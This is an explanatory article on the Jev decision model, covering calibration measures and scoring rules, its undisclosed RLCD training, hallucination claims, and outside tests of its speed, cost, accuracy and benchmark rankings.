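If the desk has time for only 30 replies, the first model is far more useful. The 30 messages it rates at 0.70 or 0.90 include 23 of the 34 urgent ones. The second model gives no reason to prefer any message, so the desk has to pick at random and reaches about 10 urgent ones. Both models correctly predict 34 urgent messages in total, which would help a manager plan staffing. The ICLR Blogposts article *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* likewise says that a calibrated model gives reliable estimates of average gains and losses but may still be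 no use for deciding individual cases.

AUROC is a common measure of how well a model tells yes cases from no cases. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen yes case a higher probability than a randomly chosen no case, with ties counting as half. The first model has an AUROC of 0.86, and the second has 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

A model can also have the opposite fault, ranking messages well but reporting inaccurate probabilities. Suppose the first model reported 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99 for its four groups. The messages would stay in the same order, and the desk would answer the same 30. But a program that treats everything above 0.9 as nearly certain would be wrong about 7 of those 30. Molas thinks Jev is closer to this case, and advises developers to treat its outputs as good scores for ranking rather than as reliable probabilities.

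### Scores that reward honest probabilities

To train or test a model for calibration, developers need a score that is best when the model reports the probability it really has grounds for. The best known is the Brier score, which *RL-ARC* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, describes as the mean squared error between the stated confidence and what happened. If the model says *q*, the loss is (1 − *q*)² when the answer is yes and *q*² when it is no. If the true probability of yes is *p*, the expected loss is:

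L(*q*) = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

Its derivative with respect to *q* is

L′(*q*) = −2*p*(1 − *q*) + 2(1 − *p*)*q* = 2(*q* − *p*)

This is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the loss is smallest at *q* = *p*. Rearranging the expected loss shows what a dishonest answer costs:

L(*q*) = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecast equals *p*. With *p* = 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, a forecast of 0.9 has 0.25, and a forecast of 1 has 0.30.

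Squaring the distance between *q* and the outcome matters because a model trained on the unsquared distance would learn to exaggerate. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, reporting 0.7 would give an average loss of 0.42, while reporting 1 would give only 0.30. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if reporting the true probability is the only way to get the best average score.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its loss is −ln *q* if the answer is yes and −ln(1 − *q*) if it is no, and setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero again gives *q* = *p*. The difference is in how hard the two scores punish confident mistakes:

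| Probability given to yes when the answer is no | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | infinite |

*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports that Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly 0 in 6.2% of messages. These zeros may be very small probabilities that were rounded, but even one makes the average logarithmic loss infinite, while the Brier score stays finite.

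Both scores also reward a model for distinguishing likely cases from unlikely ones. In the 100-message example, both models are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average Brier loss of 0.133, while the model that always outputs 0.34 has a loss of 0.224.

### Expected calibration error

Most tests of calibration report the expected calibration error (ECE) instead. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for example 0.6 to 0.7, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

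ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose 60 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and 57 of them are right. Another 40 have a confidence of 0.65 and 20 of them are right. The first bin has no gap and the second has a gap of 0.15, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

Islam measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.086 for Jev, with 88.1% average confidence and 79.5% accuracy. The difference between those percentages, 8.6 points, equals the ECE. This can happen only if nearly all the gaps between confidence and accuracy are in the same direction, so Jev was overconfident across the scale in that test.

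A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's probabilities are useful. The model that always outputs 0.34 has an ECE of zero. Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a model sorts 20 billing messages and 20 technical ones, all with a confidence of 0.8, and gets 19 of the billing messages right but only 13 of the technical ones. It is right on 32 of 40 overall, or 80%, so its ECE is also zero. Yet the company would trust the model too much with technical messages and too little with billing messages.

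The measured error also depends on the choice of bins. If 70% of 50 answers at 0.61 are right, and 60% of another 50 at 0.69 are right, then a single bin from 0.6 to 0.7 has an average probability of 0.65 and an accuracy of 65%, so the error is zero. Splitting that bin at 0.65 gives an error of 0.09, so two testers could publish different figures for the same answers.

### What TypeSafe has published about RLCD

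TypeSafe credits Jev's calibration to its training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). The company has published the method's aim but not the method. An unrelated method from 2023, Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation, is also abbreviated RLCD.

In the launch post, Almeida says RLCD optimises for "epistemically honest probabilities" on System One tasks. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study of police crash reports, cites TypeSafe as saying that the training optimises probabilities against outcomes. Before the launch, Almeida said at the World's Fair that his approach was "definitely not RLVR", according to AI Engineer's *What's next after RLHF?* (2026). He described it as making the intelligence of pre-trained models directly useful for software, which suggests that RLCD starts from a pre-trained model. When someone asked whether the reward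 arrives throughout the process or only at the end, he talked about the shape of the API instead.

The launch post also explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which is a weaker property than calibration. A model would satisfy it if its answers at 0.98 confidence were right half the time and its answers at 0.99 were right 60% of the time, even though it would be badly overconfident.

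TypeSafe does not disclose the format of its training examples, the reward function or the loss, according to *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026). Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, a review of 28 papers from the first days after the launch, also say the reward is not public. Nobody outside the company knows how it decided which answers were right during training. That matters for a question like how frustrated a customer is, where the only "outcome" may be somebody's opinion.

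*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists strictly proper scoring rules, specifically the Brier and logarithmic scores, among the principles that TypeSafe has disclosed. The other two papers both describe the reward as undisclosed, so it is safer to treat this as a plausible guess. Such a rule would be an obvious choice of reward for a method with RLCD's aim. It would also fit Almeida's denial that the method is RLVR, because the reward would depend on the probabilities and not just on whether the answer was right.

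TypeSafe's own tests don't settle whether the training worked. They use the predictions of the largest external models as reference probabilities, as Islam points out, and the launch post doesn't give a figure for calibration error. Jev can score well on these tests by repeating the reference models' mistakes, so a good score doesn't show that its probabilities are calibrated. Using these models as the reference is also somewhat inconsistent with Almeida's complaint that LLMs are overconfident.

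### Published methods with similar aims

Researchers knew before Jev that training could damage a model's calibration. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the pre-trained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions and that post-training made its calibration worse. GPT-4's post-training included RLHF, so the finding supports part of Almeida's complaint about chat models. But it concerned one old model, and later work has found a similar problem with a different kind of reward, along with a way to reduce the problem.

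*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) deals with RLVR, in which an answer typically earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is 30% sure loses nothing by guessing, and gains nothing by admitting its doubt. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, such rewards often make calibration worse and increase wrong answers on other kinds of problem. The proposed method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, then write both an answer and a confidence *q*. The reward is:

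*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier loss. If the chosen answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out as:

E[*R*] = *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

Whatever answer the model gives, it scores highest by reporting *q* = *p*. Its score is then *p*², which is greatest for the answer most likely to be right.

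The second result depends on the choice of calibration loss. A model could avoid any calibration loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a confidence of zero. Under the Brier version, this gives a reward of 0, which is never more than the *p*² expected from giving its best answer with accurate confidence. With logarithmic loss, the wrong answer can score higher. If the best answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving it with 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, compared with 0 for the wrong answer. The wrong answer scores higher whenever that chance is below about 65%.

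*Beyond Binary Rewards*, from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, reports that RLCR improves both accuracy and calibration. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* suggests finance and medicine as possible uses. Other groups continued in this direction in 2026. In January, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues proposed a calibration-aware form of reinforcement learning for LLMs that make decisions, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. In October, *RL-ARC* built on RLCR's combination of correctness and Brier loss, aiming to improve calibration without giving up much accuracy.

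RLCR relies on a model that writes out its reasoning and confidence, so it is slower than Jev. Several independent projects have tried to reproduce RLCD in models that return probabilities directly. One of these, Eve-RLCD, described in *Hidden Risks of Jev*, starts from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It first trains the model on labelled examples, then adjusts the probabilities using REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that samples an answer and makes it more likely if it earns a high reward.

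*Qwen-Audio-Jev* (2026), which makes decisions about sound recordings, follows the same two stages with a reward based on the Brier score. For questions with ordered levels, it adds a ranked probability score, which accounts for the distance between levels. Suppose a customer is angry and two models each assign "angry" a probability of 0.34, but one puts the remaining 0.66 on "frustrated" and the other puts it on "calm". The Brier score gives both the same loss. The ranked score adds up squared errors in the cumulative probabilities, so the second model's loss is three times as large.

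*Chinese Decision* (2026) combines three scores. One is logarithmic and is cut off at −9.21, the natural logarithm of one in ten thousand, so that no single mistake can bring an infinite penalty. The project didn't train its larger models without the RLCD step for comparison, so it is unclear how much the step helped.

Reinforcement learning may not help much, at least in these open versions. A chess program needs it because whether a series of moves worked is clear only at the end. A decision model answers in one step, and its training examples already contain the right answer, so the developer can calculate the Brier or logarithmic loss directly and reduce it with ordinary supervised training. In *Qwen-Audio-Jev*, the expected reward is the scoring loss with its sign reversed. TypeSafe may be doing something cleverer, but "reinforcement learning" in the name doesn't establish that.

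Tang and Zheng describe a more direct comparison by Ren and colleagues, who trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two ways. One version returned typed answers. The other wrote its answer like a normal LLM, and the researchers read off the probabilities of the permitted answer tokens. The typed version was somewhat better at telling cases apart, with an AUROC of 0.972 compared with 0.950. After a correction called temperature scaling, both had a calibration error of 0.050.

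Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1:

*p*ₖ′ = *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

The tester picks the *T* that works best on some labelled examples. With *T* = 2, an overconfident 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The order of the options never changes, and an option at exactly 0 stays at 0. For the model in this experiment, adjusting this one number was enough to make ordinary token probabilities as well calibrated as those of a purpose-built decision model. It is not known whether the same is true of Jev because, as Tang and Zheng note, public evidence isn't enough to separate the effect of RLCD from that of Jev's size, data and architecture.

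### "Can't hallucinate"

Almeida claims that Jev can't hallucinate because it chooses from a fixed list of answers. The list does rule out some real failures, such as making up a refund policy, which an LLM can do when it replies to a customer.

But people usually mean something broader by hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, uses the word for plausible but incorrect statements that a model produces instead of admitting uncertainty. Jev always has to choose from a fixed set of answers, so it can admit uncertainty only through its probabilities. If it labels a billing problem "technical" with a probability of 0.95, the program acts on a plausible, confident and false answer, much as if an LLM had written one. By this definition, the claim would be true only if Jev never gave a wrong answer a high probability.

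Jev can return a high probability when nothing in the state justifies it. Islam cites a test in which someone asked Jev 400 times to predict the roll of a fair die. Jev chose face 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19.0% of the time. A calibrated answer would have given each face about 17%. Molas mentions a similar case in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads, even though the prompt contained the true odds. These are stress tests, and few businesses need predictions of this kind.

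### When no option fits

Something similar can happen when the correct answer is missing from the list. Many models turn each option's total into a share with the same formula as the bag-of-words classifier, and the shares don't change if every total falls by the same amount. Billing got 68% there from totals of 3, 2, 0 and 0, and would also get 68% from −7, −8, −10 and −10. A soup recipe could therefore fit all four teams badly and still go to billing with 68%, because it fits the others even worse. Jev may calculate its totals differently, but its choice probabilities also have to sum to 1, so they only show how well each option fits relative to the others.

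*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) measured how Jev behaves when no option is correct by removing every correct option from lists in three datasets. Jev's average confidence in its wrong answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.83. When "none of the above" was added, Jev picked it 95% to 100% of the time if the wrong options came from unrelated examples. If the wrong options belonged with the question, Jev picked it 84% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, but only 37% of the time on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Jevals' advice to add an "other" option is therefore sound for messages unrelated to the listed options, such as a soup recipe. It offers much less protection against a message that looks like a billing problem but belongs to a team missing from the list.

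*When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) used synthetic numerical and symbolic records. It links some of Jev's difficulty in rejecting lists that lack the right answer to arithmetic, which TypeSafe's documentation already warns about.

Even when the right answer is present, the other options affect its probability. Under the classifier's formula, the odds between billing and technical depend only on those two teams' totals, so adding a fifth team would leave the odds unchanged. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), however, found that every option added to Jev's list shifted the odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival by more than the normal variation between runs, and that the distortion grew each time the list doubled.

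A developer can avoid this by asking a separate noul for each team, since Jev answers each question independently. The soup recipe can then get a low probability from all four. Using separate nouls lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points in the same study, but it may improve calibration. Tang and Zheng report one simulation of survey populations in which separate nouls, rescaled to sum to 1, were much better calibrated than a choice, and Molas cites another experiment that also favoured nouls.

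### The same message at two companies

Molas's main argument is that no model can be calibrated for every user, however good its training. Suppose a certain kind of wording is nine times as common in urgent messages as in other messages. By Bayes' rule, the odds that such a message is urgent are nine times the odds for messages in general:

P(urgent | wording) / P(not urgent | wording) = 9 × P(urgent) / P(not urgent)

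At a company where half of messages are urgent, the odds are 9 to 1 and the correct probability is 0.9. At a company where only a tenth are urgent, the odds are 1 to 1 and the correct probability is 0.5. If both send Jev the same message and question, its input is identical, so it gives both the same probability, which can't be correct for both. A developer could include the company's usual share of urgent messages in the state, but the coin example is a reason to check that Jev uses this information.

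Companies may also differ in what they count as urgent, or receive messages unlike anything in the training data. Outside tests have found Jev overconfident on banking messages and underconfident on Texas crash reports.

Molas suggests that a company correct the probabilities using a few hundred of its own labelled examples, and Islam found that a temperature fitted on 50 examples removed about a third of the error. This requires a little of the labelling that a zero-shot model was meant to avoid. Because Jev's probabilities shift with the list of options, a company that adds a fifth team should check whether the correction still holds.

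## September and October 2026: tests of Jev's speed, cost and accuracy

TypeSafe promoted Jev mainly on its speed and price. In the launch post, Almeida gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds for Jev and 3 to 329 seconds for frontier LLMs, and says Jev is 40 to 200 times faster. The response times allow ratios from 6 to 4,700, but he limits the comparison to equally capable LLMs and to questions that suit Jev. *The Thirty-Cent Judge* (paddo, 2026) quotes more precise figures from the launch, 193 times faster and 444 times cheaper than frontier LLMs, before trying the model on a real backlog of work.

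Almeida also claims that Jev is about as intelligent as existing LLMs on suitable tasks. In TypeSafe's own tests of eight workflows, Jev scored 68% and tied for third place with an OpenAI model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *OpenAI给GPT-6装上“快脑”！100毫秒做决策，API全面开放* (2026). The answer key came from two LLMs, GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, so the 68% measures agreement with them. Tang and Zheng add that TypeSafe's comparison software asks the LLMs to write out their probabilities, and producing this extra text slows them down.

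### Speed: from 1.1 to 355 times faster

Some outside tests found much smaller advantages for Jev than TypeSafe's had, and others found larger ones. Jevals compared the median response times of Jev and six LLMs in results released on September 18. On the payout complaint, Jev took 0.45 seconds, about a third of Gemini's time. In one of the papers that Tang and Zheng review, Li and colleagues used both Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to judge other models' answers. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, timed the newer Jev 1.14 and two small LLMs at their highest settings.

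| Measured by | Jev | Compared with | Jev's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jevals | 0.44–0.48 s | six LLMs, 0.53–2.21 s | 1.1 to 5 times |
| Li and colleagues | 0.15 s | GPT-6 Astra, 1.89 s | 13 times |
| Artificial Analysis | 0.092 s | GPT-6 Luna, 11.34 s | 123 times |
| Artificial Analysis | 0.092 s | Claude Haiku 5.5, 32.65 s | 355 times |

Most of the spread comes from how much text the LLM generates. Luna and Haiku are the smaller models in their families, but at the highest setting they reason at length before answering. TypeSafe's claim of 40 to 200 times is therefore plausible when Jev is compared with a model that reasons, but wrong when it is compared with a small, fast one.

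Network delay lowers the ratio of an LLM's response time to Jev's, because it adds roughly the same time to both. If Jev needs 0.1 seconds of computing and an LLM needs 1 second, Jev is ten times faster. With 0.3 seconds of network delay added to each, the totals are 0.4 and 1.3 seconds, and Jev is only about three times faster. TypeSafe generally ran its published tests from laptops on the US West Coast, where its service was based. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) reports a median response time of 0.65 seconds for Jev, outside TypeSafe's stated range, when requests were sent one at a time from a server in Germany.

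Results also depend on the number of questions per request. In another study from Tang and Zheng's review, asking Jev for all 17 labels of a contract at once took a median of 1.22 seconds, compared with 1.15 seconds for one label. Seventeen separate requests in a row would have taken about 20 seconds. Tests with dozens of questions per request therefore favour Jev over an LLM that has to write every answer, and tests with only one question leave out much of this advantage.

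Some programs can also avoid the wait by storing answers to repeated requests. In a study of network management, this reduced the median difference in response time between Jev and an LLM to less than a millisecond.

Jev's speed can help it play video games. In Ably's Pong demonstration, Jev made 47 decisions in 12 seconds, while an LLM made two or three. In Opper AI's *jevman*, each model plays 100 games of Pac-Man in real time. At every junction, the game sends the model the maze as JSON and gives it two seconds to choose a direction. According to 智东西, Jev 1.14 came first in late October with an average of 3,597 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna came eighth with 2,568.

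Jev did less well in games without time pressure. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) had it choose every action in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. It completed 35% of them, while Qwen3.8-27B, an open LLM from Alibaba, completed 54.5%. Jev often repeated actions that had achieved nothing. On a slippery grid with holes, it almost never stepped away from the goal to avoid falling in.

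### Cost: sometimes no saving at all

Jevals reports that 1,000 decisions cost $0.029 to $0.043 with Jev and $0.023 to $1.50 with the six LLMs. The cheapest LLM could cost less than Jev, while the most expensive cost up to about 50 times as much. Benchmark Heaven reports $0.040 for Jev, $0.242 for GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort and $0.594 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the two LLMs cost about 6 and 15 times as much as Jev.

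Jev saves a factor of 444 only when compared with a very expensive LLM. Benchmark Heaven's average decision has about 950 input tokens, which cost $0.00004 with Jev. An LLM at the top of Almeida's price range charges $10 per million input tokens and about $50 per million output tokens. The same input with a 165-token reply would cost $0.0178, about 444 times as much. Few developers would pay that to sort support messages if a model at a fiftieth of the price did it equally well.

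The format of a request can affect its cost more than the choice of model does. hev mind's *Jev has company* (2026) tested decision models on reranking, which means sorting search results by relevance, with 30 documents per query. Jev and Perplexity's decision model performed almost equally well, scoring 0.5009 and 0.5015, where 1 is a perfect order. Jev cost $0.54 per 1,000 queries. Perplexity's model cost $0.40 when it chose among the 30 documents in one question, but $11.59 when it received 30 questions in a batch. In the batch format, Jev took a median of 192 milliseconds and Perplexity's model 2,008.

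Tang and Zheng found a similar contradiction between two papers by the same research group. One reported that Jev was about 70% cheaper than DeepSeek, and the other that it was 1.7 times as expensive per call. The papers used different workloads.

The total cost can be very low even for a large backlog. paddo had 9,081 uncertain product matches, too many for human reviewers ever to clear. Jev went through them in 13 minutes for 32 cents and classified about a fifth as fit to publish. In the one case where Jev and a human reviewer disagreed, paddo agreed with Jev. The test is good evidence about cost but weak evidence about accuracy, because nobody had checked most of the matches.

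### Accuracy on 37 public datasets

Deußer and colleagues ran a much broader test. They sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets, with one fixed question format per dataset and no examples, and paid $9.15 for the main run. They gave the same requests to Qwen3.8-27B and to Google's smaller Gemma-4-E4B. Each possible answer had a short code, such as A or B, and the researchers read the probability that each LLM gave each code as its next token, so neither LLM wrote a reply.

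| Task | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 96.5% | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| Bank customers' messages, 77 categories | 79.7% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| Requests to an assistant, 151 categories | 89.5% | 88.8% | 68.3% |
| Reading comprehension, 122 language varieties | 86.7% | 77.8% | 68.4% |
| Common-sense puzzles (WinoGrande) | 91.4% | 76.3% | 61.6% |
| Whether one text supports or contradicts another (ANLI) | 73.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
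| Emotion in short posts | 58.5% | 57.1% | 56.9% |

Jev beat Qwen on 27 datasets, lost on nine and tied on one, and it beat Gemma on all 37. Eleven of its leads over Qwen were statistically significant by the researchers' test, and none of Qwen's leads were. Many of the gaps were small, though. On sorting messages, the main use TypeSafe intends for Jev, it led Qwen by one or two percentage points.

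Jev's accuracy also depends heavily on the language. On the reading test, where guessing would give 25%, it scored 97.2% in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde.

Jev trails stronger LLMs more clearly, and Tang and Zheng list several examples from the first 28 papers. Jev was 5.8 points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro at drawing conclusions from contracts. As a judge of other models' answers, it trailed GPT-6 Astra by 14.6 points on one benchmark and by 19.8 on the hard part of another. Papers that found Jev equal to an LLM often used tests that were too easy to separate them, such as 20 scientific choices, all of which Jev and several LLMs got right.

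*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) shows that the gap between Jev and GPT-5.6 can vary widely between datasets. The models had to judge whether a text was for, against or neutral towards something. On one dataset, Jev's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was within two points of GPT-5.6's on every class. On the other, Jev scored 57 for "against" and 60 for "favor", while GPT-5.6 scored 79 and 83.

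### Calibration in the same tests

The Bonn team's calibration results are mixed for TypeSafe. Over 279,925 choice answers, Jev's expected calibration error was 0.028, compared with 0.063 for Qwen and 0.208 for Gemma. But three large datasets supplied most of those answers. When all 33 datasets were weighted equally, Jev's average error was 0.074 and Qwen's was 0.075. By that average, Qwen, an ordinary open LLM, was about as well calibrated as Jev when the researchers read its probabilities directly instead of asking it to write them.

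Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 choice datasets, and most overconfident where it was least accurate. On the banking messages, Deußer and colleagues measured an error of 0.087, and Islam measured 0.086 on a smaller sample from the same dataset. In Islam's test, answers to which Jev gave a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, while those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time.

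Even so, the probabilities helped identify reliable answers. The half of Jev's banking answers with the highest probabilities was 96.3% accurate, compared with 79.7% for all of them. The equivalent half of Qwen's answers was 94.5% accurate.

Jev had a different fault on yes-or-no questions. When it had to spot prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack an AI model, it raised no false alarms but missed half of the attacks. It ranked attacks above harmless texts very well, with an AUROC of 0.982, but gave many of them a probability below 0.5. When it had to check texts for 28 separate emotions or for a list of unfair contract terms, its probabilities were too high. It gave "yes" an average probability of 21%, but the correct answer was "yes" only 4% of the time.

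Wording can matter as much as the choice of model. When *TypedBench* (2026) restated a rule without changing its meaning, the accuracy of the strongest model it tested moved by 24 points. In an experiment described by Tang and Zheng, researchers swapped the names "yes" and "no" but kept their definitions in place. Jev tended to follow the name instead of the definition, and its AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581 as a result. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) points out that a type check can't catch such errors.

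### Suspiciously good mathematics

Jev got 96.0% of the college mathematics questions right in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, despite its documented weakness at arithmetic. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev did better on MMLU's calculation-heavy subjects (94.3%) than on the others (91.3%). Both open models did worse on the calculation-heavy subjects, with Qwen scoring 74.7% on them and 83.0% on the rest. On C-Eval, a Chinese set of exam questions, Jev did worse at calculation, as the open models had on MMLU, and scored only 59.6% in high-school mathematics.

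The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that Jev had seen the MMLU questions in training, but they can't confirm this without access to TypeSafe's data. When they moved every answer to a different letter, Jev still scored 94.3%, so it had not simply memorised letters. When they removed the questions and showed only the answers, its score fell to 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it could not recognise the right answer from the list alone. Jev could still have memorised whole questions with their answers. Changing the numbers in the questions would be a better test, which the researchers leave for later work.

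*Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) reports that Jev scored 91.3% on MMLU and 82.3% on a harder version, MMLU-Pro. The older GPT-4o scored 87.2% and 72.6%. Both Jev and the LLMs may have been trained on the test questions, so nobody knows which the comparison favors. The datasets where Jev's score fits its known weaknesses are safer evidence.

### Rankings

By October several public rankings covered decision models, and Jev's place in them ranged from first to seventh. The scoring rules explain part of this. Benchmark Heaven's JevBench, scored on September 20, compared 21 systems on 534 decisions. Jev got 100% of the easy ones right, 99.0% of the standard ones, 94.5% of those that involved judging answers and 74.1% of the hard ones. Benchmark Heaven then multiplies four marks out of 100 and takes the fourth root:

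score = (intelligence × calibration × speed × cost)^(1/4)

Jev's overall score is (90.4 × 82.7 × 83.3 × 52.0)^(1/4) = 75.4, the highest in the ranking. GPT-5.6 Luna had better marks for intelligence (97) and calibration (90), but its mark for cost was 28 and it came eleventh. Without the cost mark, Luna would score about 88, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 87 and Jev 85. A service called classifier.dev, which runs Jev under a flat-rate plan, got 84.8 on the full formula, mostly because the calculation assumes a customer uses the whole plan. Benchmark Heaven leaves it out of the ranking to avoid listing the same model twice.

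By October 5, two open models had passed Jev on JevBench, according to the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR. On the same date, Jev still led the open models by 57.91 to 57.44 on the Jev Decision Index, a separate ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that averages 38 benchmarks. In late October, 智东西 listed Jev seventh and OpenAI's Decisions API fourteenth on AIMultiple's System One Index. On the first version of Artificial Analysis's Decision Index, Jev was second and the Decisions API eleventh. *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026), produced for the software company Arize, compared eight decision models and found the leaders closely matched on accuracy, with larger differences in speed, cost and sensitivity to wording.

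Artificial Analysis replaced its index on November 8, partly to make it harder to game. The new headline score rewards accurate confidence as well as right answers:

score = 50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²)

Here *p* is the probability of the chosen answer, and *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. The formula is the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Nace AI's Drex Max v1.1 and Fastino Labs' GLiDE v1.2 led the decision models with 73 each, followed by Baseten's Mammoth 27B with 72. Jev was no longer in the top three, although only two models were faster. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, at their highest settings, scored 77 and 76.

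In one part of the new index, each of 1,500 documents comes with 15 questions, and a model passes a document only if it answers all 15 correctly. Drex Max answered 97% of the questions correctly but passed only 63% of the documents, which is what independent errors would give (0.97¹⁵ ≈ 0.63). Haiku answered 99% correctly and passed 92%. The two-point difference in accuracy matters a lot for a program that needs every answer about a document to be correct.

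### "Only a classifier"

Critics say that Jev is just a zero-shot classifier, and Jevals largely agrees, noting mainly that Jev's categories can change with every request. Tang and Zheng quote TypeSafe's reply that Jev is "neither small nor an LLM", which may be true but doesn't rule out its being a classifier. It is more useful for developers to know whether a cheaper or more familiar tool does the same job.

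Small open classifiers mostly don't match Jev's quality. Benchmark Heaven included GLiNER2, a general classifier that also accepts new labels without training. It scored 56 for intelligence, compared with Jev's 90, and 24 for calibration, compared with Jev's 83. At an estimated $0.0037 per 1,000 decisions, about a tenth of Jev's price, it may still be good enough for easy sorting.

Ordinary LLMs come much closer to Jev if the developer reads their answer probabilities directly, as Deußer and colleagues did. SemIf, which does this with Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B and no extra training, came second to Jev on JevBench with a score of 74.7. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports that the same model, also without extra training, answered 188 of JevBench's 231 public questions correctly (81.4%). A version that other developers had trained specifically for decisions got 79.7%.

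Tang and Zheng found that 21 of 27 early papers on Jev left this comparison out, testing it only against LLMs that wrote their answers or against no LLM at all. The five that clearly included it found no separate gain in accuracy from the typed format. Jev's accuracy probably comes mainly from the strength of its underlying model and its training, which competitors can try to match. However, developers who want to read probabilities themselves need a model that exposes them and somewhere to run it.

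Jev usually scored lower than models trained on the task. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) tested Jev against the models in 24 published language-processing papers, using each paper's test data and scoring. Jev was given only a question built from the paper's definitions. It matched or beat the original model on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original had been trained on the paper's own labelled data. The selection deliberately included many hard cases, so the success rate on everyday tasks may be higher. On the median test set, Jev reached 86% of the original score, at $0.05 per 1,000 items.

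Jev did best when there were few labels and their names were clear. It succeeded on five of the six test sets with two labels, and on none of the five with more than 300. Its failures most often came from labeling conventions that weren't clear from the label names. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, the annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. A support desk has a similar convention if it sends bounced payouts with an error code to the technical team.

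Šuppa and Kopčan then allowed 500 labelled examples for training, plus a separate set for checking. Correcting Jev's probabilities and automatically rewriting its questions closed a median of 72% of the gap to the original method, for about $1.66 per search. Small classifiers trained on the same examples closed 59%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B (training it further on the labelled examples) closed 97%, but requires a suitable graphics processor and someone who knows how to do it. Companies with no labels or with categories that change weekly therefore have a good reason to start with Jev. A company with fixed categories and a few hundred labelled messages can get more accurate answers by training its own model.

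## September 15 to October 9: how fast Jev spread, and how far the figures can be trusted

TypeSafe opened early access to Jev on Tuesday, September 15, and released a launch video that went viral. Almeida credits the video with attracting executives, developers and investors, and with the speed of the funding round, according to *a16z领投，AI决策模型Jev爆火数周即完成8.7亿融资，估值75亿美元*, an article by 潘 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that draws on Bloomberg and TechCrunch. Trying Jev cost developers almost nothing, and a great many did so in September. Programmers posted demonstrations of it sorting email, spotting writing mistakes and playing games.

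By September 17, Jev was also available on the AI Gateway run by Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps. The gateway gives developers access to models from many companies through one account. TechCrunch published an interview with Almeida on September 18, and Jev spread quickly among developers over the following weekend.

By September 21, TypeSafe had opened Jev to everyone, with no waitlist. 龙 reports in *速度快193倍、成本低444倍* that new users got $5 of free credit, enough for about 120 million tokens. In October, TypeSafe's website still described Jev as in early access.

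Demand exceeded what TypeSafe had prepared for, and the service briefly stopped responding properly. The company, which had just over 20 employees in October, turned for extra capacity to Modal Labs, which runs AI models for other companies.

### One team in eight on Vercel

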